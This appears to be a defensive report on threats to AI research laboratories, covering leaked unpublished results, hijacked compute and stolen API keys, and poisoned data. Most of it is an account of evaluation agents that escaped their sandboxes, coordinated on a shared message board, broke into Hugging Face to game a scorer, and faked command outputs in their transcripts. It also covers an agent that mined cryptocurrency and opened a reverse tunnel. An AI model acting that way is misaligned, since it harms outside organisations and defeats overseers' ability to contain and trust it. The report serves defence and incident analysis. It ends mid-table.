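According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI denied it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

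Before the release, a thief who gained access to the results store could have taken years' worth of publications at once. As plain text, the whole collection would probably transfer in minutes, even over a one-megabit-per-second link.

The value of such a collection is hard to judge because many of the results may be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the collection, but the share with faults is probably higher, since reviewers had had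 only a day or two to check them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This greatly reduces the risk of a logical error. But as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, the check doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

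The Lean version also has to match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the two in the Navier–Stokes solution. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

A laboratory with hundreds of unchecked results could estimate how valuable each would be if correct and check the most valuable first. It should protect unchecked results as if they were correct, because it can relax protection later but can't undo a leak.

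However, secrecy makes results harder to check. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Mathematicians object that this kind of secrecy makes errors more likely. More reviewers would probably find mistakes sooner, but each of them could also leak the proof.

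In its October release, OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the compute used for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such work, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model to repeat the results.

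### How the law changes the cost of a leak

When a proof leaks, its owner mainly loses credit, because neither European nor US law allows patents on theorems as such. When the result is an enzyme or a drug, a leak can also prevent the owner from patenting it.

Under the European Patent Convention, an invention must be new compared with everything available to the public before the filing date, a standard lawyers call absolute novelty. The inventor's own disclosures count too, if a skilled reader could reproduce the invention from them.

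The European Patent Convention has a narrow six-month exception for disclosures that result from an "evident abuse" against the applicant, such as a breach of confidence. In 1995, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office refused to apply it when a government patent office had published an application early by mistake. A laboratory whose own agent posted a result by mistake would probably be refused the exception too.

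US law is more lenient because it gives inventors one year to file after they disclose an invention. The same grace period covers disclosures by someone who got the invention from them. But it doesn't fully protect them from what other people publish before they file. An improved version of a leaked invention may count against their application. This could affect PowerCool, since contestants in the speedrun soon built on it.

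A patent also needs a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an AI system can't be one. The US Patent Office's November 2025 guidance, which replaced its 2024 version, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan isn't enough.

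A result's value therefore depends partly on the record of human contributions. A company that advertises a discovery as autonomous may create evidence against its own patent, unless its scientists later conceived something patentable, such as a way to use the enzyme. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a fully AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it came about. A company that was equally open about a fully AI-generated invention could have no inventor to name on its patent.

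Trade-secret law doesn't require a human inventor, so it may be the main protection for results that agents produce alone. Under US federal law, the information must have economic value because it isn't generally known, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test.

The measures don't have to be perfect, but a laboratory would have a weaker case if it gave its agents open network access or sent results to an outside service without confidentiality terms. An instruction to post only to Slack might not be enough on its own, especially now that OpenAI has shown publicly how such an instruction can fail. Trade-secret law also allows a rival to use the same result if its agents find it independently.

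### A leak one week before filing

Suppose a laboratory's agents propose designs for an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. A chemist develops the final design and confirms that it works. The laboratory plans to file its first patent application on 15 June. On 8 June, an agent uploads the design, the method and the measurements to a public repository, and a colleague deletes them that evening.

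| When the laboratory files | European patent | US patent | Trade secret in the uploaded material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June, before the leak | Still possible | Still possible | Lost |
| 8 June, the day of the leak | Still possible | Still possible | Lost |
| 15 June, as planned | Probably lost | Still possible | Lost |
| 9 June the next year | Probably lost | Probably lost | Lost |

Deleting the upload reduces copying but doesn't restore novelty, because the public could already read it. The laboratory can still keep secret anything the upload left out, such as failed designs.

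The second row of the table matters most for planning. Under European law, only disclosures made before the filing date count against a patent, so a laboratory that notices the leak within hours can still save its European patent by filing that day. If the European rights were worth $4 million, a laboratory that noticed the next morning could lose all of it. A laboratory can prepare by keeping a draft application ready for each of its most valuable results. A US provisional application needs no formal claims and can support a European application filed within a year, but it has to describe the invention fully.

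### What to record for each result

The example shows that the harm from a leak depends on facts that a results store may not hold. A laboratory should record five attributes for each result:

| Attribute | What to record | Entry for the enzyme on 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What the result would be worth if correct, and to whom | High; recycling companies would want it |
| Sensitivity | Who may see it and why, including any duty to a partner or risk of misuse | Five named staff; no outside services |
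| Time until publication | The planned date of filing or release, and what must happen first | Eight days until filing; the lawyer still has to approve the draft |
| Provenance | The model and version, prompts, data and documents used, and each human decision, with dates | Agents proposed 40 designs; the chemist devised the final one on 20 May |
| Verification status | What someone checked, how, and in which version | One laboratory has confirmed it; nobody has repeated the test |

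The provenance entry should record whether the work used anyone's confidential material, since a dispute like the one over the enzymes may depend on that. Like any other log, the entry needs protection from unauthorised readers and from edits by the agents it describes.

For a mathematical result, the verification entry should include the exact statement that the computer checked and record whether a person has compared it with the manuscript. An entry that read only "Verified in Lean" would have hidden the mismatch that Hansen's team found.

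The entries need updating because filing a patent application reduces the harm from a leak, and a failed replication can remove most of a result's value. A new result with no entry should stay under the strictest access rules until a person reviews it.

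## Computing power: hijacked clusters and agents that divert it

When a stranger uses an hour of processor time, the owner loses that hour, whereas someone who copies an unpublished result leaves the original with its owner.

Stolen compute is, in principle, easier to notice than a stolen file. The theft adds to the bill on rented machines, while on machines the laboratory owns it adds little cost beyond electricity but makes other people's jobs wait longer in the queue. An intruder who runs a program on a cluster is also on the same machines as the laboratory's data, code and keys, and may steal those too.

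### The ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program across many machines, and AI developers use it to train, tune and run models. Users send programs to a Ray cluster through the dashboard's Jobs API. This API did not authenticate users, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run commands on the cluster.

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported that attackers were doing this and named the flaw ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them already running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the machine. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattacks, lists education and biopharma among the sectors affected.

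Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. This loose estimate is based on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive machines, and is a poor guide to what the victims lost.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. The attackers identified vulnerable machines by sending Ray dashboards across the internet a small job that instructed each machine to contact a server they were monitoring. Another program counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them, and Ray's scheduler then started the attackers' software on every machine in the cluster. The attackers also used compromised clusters to search for new victims.

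The attackers took 60% of the cluster's capacity, which left enough running that the owner was less likely to notice straight away. They also gave their miners the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. A laboratory that relies on the cluster's own dashboard could therefore miss the theft. It should compare the dashboard with an outside measurement, such as the cloud provider's meter or the machines' power draw.

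One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. If the attackers used 60% of it, they were taking about $4,900 worth of computing a day. Their scripts also killed rival mining programs and sometimes the owners' programs, so the attack could stop experiments as well as slow them.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers open to the internet at over 200,000 in one part of their report and over 230,000 in another. Neither figure is the number of victims, because some of the servers were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

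### What else the attackers could reach

In the first campaign, Oligo found passwords for production databases and keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. A thief could use the OpenAI keys to spend the victim's credits, and the Hugging Face keys to overwrite the victim's models, which could spread the harm to anyone who downloaded them.

In the second campaign, one server was connected to a shared drive that held a 240 GB compressed archive of years of a company's work, including source code, datasets and AI models. Such an archive may be worth far more to a competitor than the processors.

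The evidence that attackers could take this material is stronger than the evidence that they did. Job histories show attackers copying password files in the first campaign, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers extracted database passwords in the second. The report establishes only that attackers could have accessed the archive. An owner who can't tell from the logs whether anything was taken has to replace every key on the cluster and treat unpublished work as possibly leaked.

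### A flaw or a misuse of the design

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, the missing check on the Jobs API. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the public record of the flaw, which includes Anyscale's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

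This is a reasonable defence of the design, since Ray is meant to run whatever code its users submit. According to Oligo, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually control who can submit jobs, but postponed the change because it was complex and might break existing software.

Oligo replied that people were following instructions when they exposed their clusters. Ray's own guide to one common kind of installation encouraged users to make the dashboard available on every network connection. Many security scanners also skip disputed flaws, so a team could run a scanner every week without getting a warning.

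Both sides have a point, but the second campaign suggests that a warning in the documentation wasn't enough. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that no patched version was available. Whichever side is right, the trust boundary in a threat model runs around the cluster, and the operator has to enforce it with a firewall and a login in front of the dashboard. Anyscale offers a free tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

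### The ROME agent

An agent inside a cluster can also divert processors to mining, as the ShadowRay attackers did from outside. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a joint team at Alibaba, describes this happening during agent training. The report introduces ROME, an open-source model for tasks such as programming in a terminal. Part of the training was reinforcement learning on tasks the agent attempted in a sandbox.

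Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. Logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. The team had first suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the alerts recurred across several runs, so the team compared their times with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

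In one case the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside the network to an outside address. Someone at that address could use such a tunnel to send commands into the network, even if the firewall blocked incoming connections. The team also reports that the agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's tasks did not include instructions to do either of these things.

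The firewall's records match the training logs, which is good evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic. The rest is much less certain, because the team's description of the incident doesn't give the number of GPUs, the hours, the cost, or the account that would have received the money. It also includes no transcripts, so outsiders can't check what the agent was trying to do.

The team calls the mining a side effect of reinforcement learning. That may be right, but mining wouldn't obviously help an agent pass a programming test. A planted instruction could also have caused it, because many of the team's tasks came from public code repositories. The team says that no prompt included a request for mining, but it doesn't describe searching the repositories' files for hidden instructions.

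It is also unclear how the traffic got out. The team says its sandbox software restricts each sandbox's network access, so either those restrictions weren't fully in force or the agent found a way around them.

Whatever the cause, a spending alert might not have caught this, because the training run already had the GPUs and the bill could have been the same whether they trained a model or mined cryptocurrency. The team later trained its models on tasks with tempting but unsafe shortcuts, paired with examples of safe solutions. This may make a repeat less likely, but the firewall provides protection even when the training fails.

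### Stolen access to hosted models

A university group that uses a hosted model may have few GPUs to hijack, but its API key gives access to an AI company's processors. In 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security company, described attackers using stolen cloud accounts in this way and estimated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because newer models cost more to use. Both estimates assume that the attacker goes undiscovered. Recorded losses are more useful, but few victims publish them.

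The best documented case comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models and runs research agents itself. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. An AI model had written most of the app, which had a fault that silently switched the login off. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent on it for the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which an AI company had given METR for free.

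METR is used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from its own large experiments, so the theft didn't stand out. Its usage dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding rate limits. And because METR wasn't paying, no bill arrived to prompt questions. Other research groups with donated credits also get no bill that could alert them to theft.

Thieves often resell stolen access. *Token Jacking*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes resellers who sell cheap access to leading models through a shared service that switches between many customers' keys. In some cases, attackers connected a stolen credential to such a service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

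Smaller organisations are less able to absorb such a loss. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a software business that normally spent $180 a month on Google's models. The owner said on Reddit that a thief ran up the charges in two days, an amount equal to 38 years of the business's normal spending. MSSP Alert describes a Sysdig case in which the victim owed $30,000 after three hours.

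| Reported by | Loss | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, the victim | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | $1,190 |
| Unit 42, a security vendor | Nearly $1 million | Not given | – |
| Tom's Hardware, from the victim's post | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,715 |
| MSSP Alert, from a security vendor | $30,000 | Three hours | $10,000 |

Someone thought these cases worth publicising, so the typical theft is probably smaller. But they show how quickly a stolen key can run up charges. Renting 64 GPUs at $3 an hour each costs $192 an hour, less than a sixth of the lowest rate in the table. A thief on a hijacked cluster can use only the processors it contains, while a hosted model may have no such limit.

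### What 72 hours of stolen compute costs

Suppose an intruder takes over 64 GPUs for 72 hours. The illustrative price of $3 an hour is at the bottom of the $3–4 range that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for renting an Nvidia A100, a common AI processor. The direct cost is:

64 GPUs × 72 hours × $3 = $13,824

The experiments planned for those three days are late, and may be delayed further while staff rebuild the machines and check recent results. Suppose the interruption lasts ten days in all, and six researchers who each cost $800 a day lose half their working time. The delay costs $2,400 a day, and its total exceeds the bill on the sixth day.

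The intruder could also read the unpublished data on the machines. The European patent rights to the plastic-degrading enzyme in the earlier example are worth $4 million, and they would probably be lost if the intruder made the design public before the laboratory filed. Even a one-in-290 chance of this happening would make the expected loss as large as the whole bill. The table uses a 2% chance.

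| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 64 × 72 × $3 | $13,824 |
| Delay | 6 people × $800 × 10 days × ½ | $24,000 |
| Exposed data | 2% × $4 million | $80,000 |
| Total | | $117,824 |

The bill is then only about 12% of the expected loss. That share varies by laboratory. A group that works on public data, with no deadline and other work to do while it waits, might lose little beyond the $13,824. A laboratory that owns its machines would have no rental bill but would still bear the other two costs.

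The cost also depends on how long the intruder stays. If the intruder stayed on the 64 GPUs for three weeks, the length of time an intruder used METR's key, the processor time alone would cost $96,768.

### Theft, denial of service and runaway spending

Three kinds of event can leave a laboratory short of compute. They can look alike on a monthly bill, but each needs a different main control.

| Event | What happens | Main control |
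|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone uses processors or a key without permission | Isolation |
| Denial of service | Authorised users can't get the processors they need | Quotas |
| Runaway spending | An authorised agent spends far more than its task is worth | Spending alerts, with a hard limit behind them |

Network isolation keeps outsiders off the cluster and stops programs on it from contacting addresses they don't need. A firewall that blocked outside access to the Ray dashboard would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers at the first step. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would have cut off the ROME agent's tunnel and probably its mining, which normally needs a connection to other miners. For hosted models, Unit 42 recommends keys that expire quickly and, where the provider allows it, work only from the laboratory's own network.

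A quota caps the share of processors that one user or project can hold, so a faulty job or a hijacked student account can't fill the whole queue. The quota does little against a thief who stays under the cap. It also fails if an intruder controls the scheduler that enforces it, so a laboratory that rents its machines should set a second cap in its cloud account.

Some attackers aim to run up the victim's AI costs. According to Business Standard (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that this was the most common technique in ATLAS's "impact" category. If the laboratory has a single spending limit, the attack also causes a denial of service, because everyone loses access once the limit is reached. Separate keys and limits for each project would confine the damage to one project.

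Isolation can't prevent runaway spending, because the agent has permission to use the processors. Suppose an agent keeps restarting a failed experiment on 64 GPUs from 6 p.m. on Friday until someone notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. At $3 per GPU-hour, those 63 hours cost $12,096. An alert at $1,000 would go out after about five hours, but perhaps nobody would read it on a Friday night. A hard limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after about ten and a half hours.

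Alerts can also arrive late. In a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop reports that billing data took ten hours to appear after a thief used the shop's key. At the fastest rate in the table of losses, a victim would owe $100,000 by then. A hard limit is safer if the provider enforces it on current usage rather than on the delayed bill. Some providers offer no such limit. METR couldn't set one on its stolen key at the time, and has since added spending alerts where possible.

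Limits also need protection from the people and agents they restrict. Unit 42 warns that a thief with a developer's account may be able to remove billing limits and switch off alerts. Only a separate account that no agent can use should therefore be able to change these settings. Experiments should also save their progress regularly, so that a job stopped by a limit does not waste the hours the laboratory has already paid for.

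## The Hugging Face incident: a laboratory's own agents as the source of harm

Spending limits protect a laboratory from its own agents, but an agent that can reach the internet can also harm other organisations. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the public hub of models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

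### An evaluation with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, though the agents could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

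OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for them to work for days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent.

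Many of the tasks probably had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate the share at 30–40% of the target programs, according to METR. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

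### From a note to an attack

The behaviour behind the attack had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service. An alert follows, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
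| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages, and restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
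| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to link its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed. The discovery in late May was probably the most useful. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know a message board existed or see why the agents' messages mattered, so they treated the problem as a compromised package service.

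About 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that over 90% took part.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not which model was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

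When Hugging Face investigated the incident, its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but hosted models refused because the logs contained attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters that caused it. A laboratory should therefore choose and test a model for analysing incidents before one occurs.

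### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster, downloaded four private code repositories and copied data from private datasets. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

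Tampering with Hugging Face's public models, datasets or published software packages could have spread the harm to anyone who downloaded them. Hugging Face found no evidence of such tampering. Agents changed one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but nobody merged it.

The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen material in a stranger's account on another service.

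Agents also compromised OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service readable without a login. They used it to regain administrator rights over the service. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

METR found that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and that finding the answers to their tasks was a secondary motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw.

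METR had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents, using the reasoning they produced as they joined the attack. The model linked 97 agents to an interest in the scorer and 89 to an interest in solutions or records of other runs. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate.

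OpenAI's account focuses more on the search for solutions. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion more broadly as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. All three accounts describe cheating, but the difference matters for defence because locking away the answer key wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce the answers.

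OpenAI's version of the scorer accepted any correct flag and didn't include the check the agents were guarding against, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

METR's account of motives is the best available, but it has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR says it disclosed every important removal.

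### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without direct internet access was cut off from the internet. But the sandbox could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to go online.

OpenAI had also expected agents in separate sandboxes to work separately, but the agents shared a service that any of them could write to, which let them exchange messages.

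The third assumption was that an internal evaluation needed fewer safeguards than a public product. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

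### The threat model as it should have stood

A threat model written before the evaluation could have included all of these entries:

| Entry | What happened in July | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor: one agent | Agents noted that Hugging Face was out of scope, and most carried on | Assume an agent may use any access it finds, whatever its instructions |
| Threat actor: agents acting together | Hundreds shared credentials and divided up the work | Give each agent separate credentials and look for patterns across runs |
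| Asset: scorer and answer keys | Agents could produce any flag, then went after the scorer | Replace published default secrets and keep the scorer out of reach |
| Asset: transcripts | Agents faked the output of some commands | Record commands and results outside any machine the agent can alter |
| Asset: shared services | The package service became a message board and a way out | Draw a trust boundary around each service and test what it can reach |
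| Asset: other organisations' systems | Agents attacked Hugging Face and used other people's accounts | Block unapproved destinations and decide who will warn a victim |

The last row is easy to leave out because the laboratory doesn't own those systems, but their owners know nothing about the evaluation and can't prepare for it.

Modelling agents one at a time would have understated the threat. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to send the others information about the scorer. An analyst who expected each agent to pursue only its own score wouldn't have predicted that.

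Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One agent stopped because it doubted it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if someone had authorised the attack. As with prompt injection, the agent followed text from an untrusted source as an instruction, so the boundary between agents needs as much protection as the boundary with the web.

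The two main reports disagree about whether agents managed to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found faked command outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR's account is more convincing because it gives specific examples, though all the fakes it found were small tests. METR found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

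### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

At both companies, agents being tested for hacking ability harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. The main difference seems to be how the agents got out. Anthropic blamed its setup of the evaluations, while OpenAI's agents defeated existing barriers. Checking for an open internet connection before each run might have prevented Anthropic's breaches, but OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have passed that check because they had no direct connection.

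### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also saw agents go beyond their tasks in July 2026. With safeguards off, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

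The rate is useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict how often a laboratory's own agents will misbehave. The sample is so small that, even if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The figure also counts runs in which an agent misbehaved, without measuring how much damage it did.

The institute had switched off safeguards that are present in normal use. In a later experiment with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Nobody has shown that the same reduction applies to the institute's tests. A hundredfold reduction would lower the institute's rate to 0.082%, and a laboratory with 100,000 runs would still expect about 82 incidents.

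The rate could also be higher than 8.2% in other settings. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Once agents can influence one another, a rate measured on separate runs is a poor guide to how the group will behave.

### Whether to model agents as insiders

An agent starts with legitimate access, like an insider, and the draft SL5 standard already treats a model that sabotages research as an insider. The disagreement is about whether a threat model should assume that an agent is hostile.

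The argument for assuming the worst about an agent is that its operator can't reliably observe its intentions, and a stolen credential does the same damage whatever the motive. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may find new flaws and attack the security controls themselves. METR's findings offer some support. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

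The objection is that making errors and pursuing the task too far explain the record better than hostility does. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents tampered with transcripts to fool an automated scorer but rarely showed interest in deceiving people. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, which a hostile intruder with stolen credentials would be unlikely to do, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering.

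The two views lead to different threat models:

| Question | If the agent may be hostile | If the agent errs or over-pursues its task |
|---|---|---|
| When is harm likely? | Whenever the agent has an opportunity | When a task is impossible, the budget is large or other agents encourage it |
| Which controls come first? | Isolation, minimal access and independent monitoring | Solvable tasks, clear limits and a way to stop without failing |
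| How far can monitors trust its reasoning? | Not far, because it may conceal its plans | Fairly far, because it usually states them |
| What might the model miss? | Faulty tasks that cause the trouble | An agent that learns to hide from people |

The objection fits the July evidence better, so it is a better guide to when an incident is likely. But it is a poor basis for containment, because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials even though the agents apparently meant it no harm. A laboratory can design its barriers for a hostile agent and also remove the impossible tasks. The extra isolation makes research agents less useful, because it removes some of their tools and connections.

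Calling agents insiders can also lead a laboratory to underestimate them, because RAND grades a human insider at only OC3. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of them worked on the attack at once, which is well beyond what one disgruntled employee could do.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and later removed the package service from its research sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

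By 26 August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Staff now had to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI was also training models to stop when a task was broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Some research had resumed under the new controls, while other work was waiting for upgrades.

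Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, but the new controls didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident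 that it had additional safeguards in place.

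## Poisoned models, papers and packages: threats to the integrity of results

If OpenAI's agents had altered Hugging Face's public models or datasets, research systems elsewhere could have built on the altered files for months. In STRIDE, this is tampering, and in research it can do more harm than theft. A laboratory still has a correct result after a theft, but it may carry a false result into later experiments, training data and publications, and the harm grows the longer nobody notices.

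### One altered measurement

Suppose the agents in the earlier plastic example measure how much plastic each of 40 enzyme designs breaks down in a day, at $400 per measurement. Design 9 is the best, at 18 milligrams. Design 17 breaks down only 12, but an intruder changes its entry in the results store to 21.

The planning agent now treats design 17 as the best so far and orders tests of 30 variants, for $12,000. One variant reaches 16 milligrams, a third better than the true figure for design 17, but it looks like a failure because the agents compare it with the stored figure of 21 milligrams. If the system keeps only changes that beat the record, as the Dublin agent did, one false entry can make it reject real improvements for a long time.

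The number also spreads:

| Where it goes | What it does there | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Results store | Ranks design 17 first | Restoring the entry from a clean copy |
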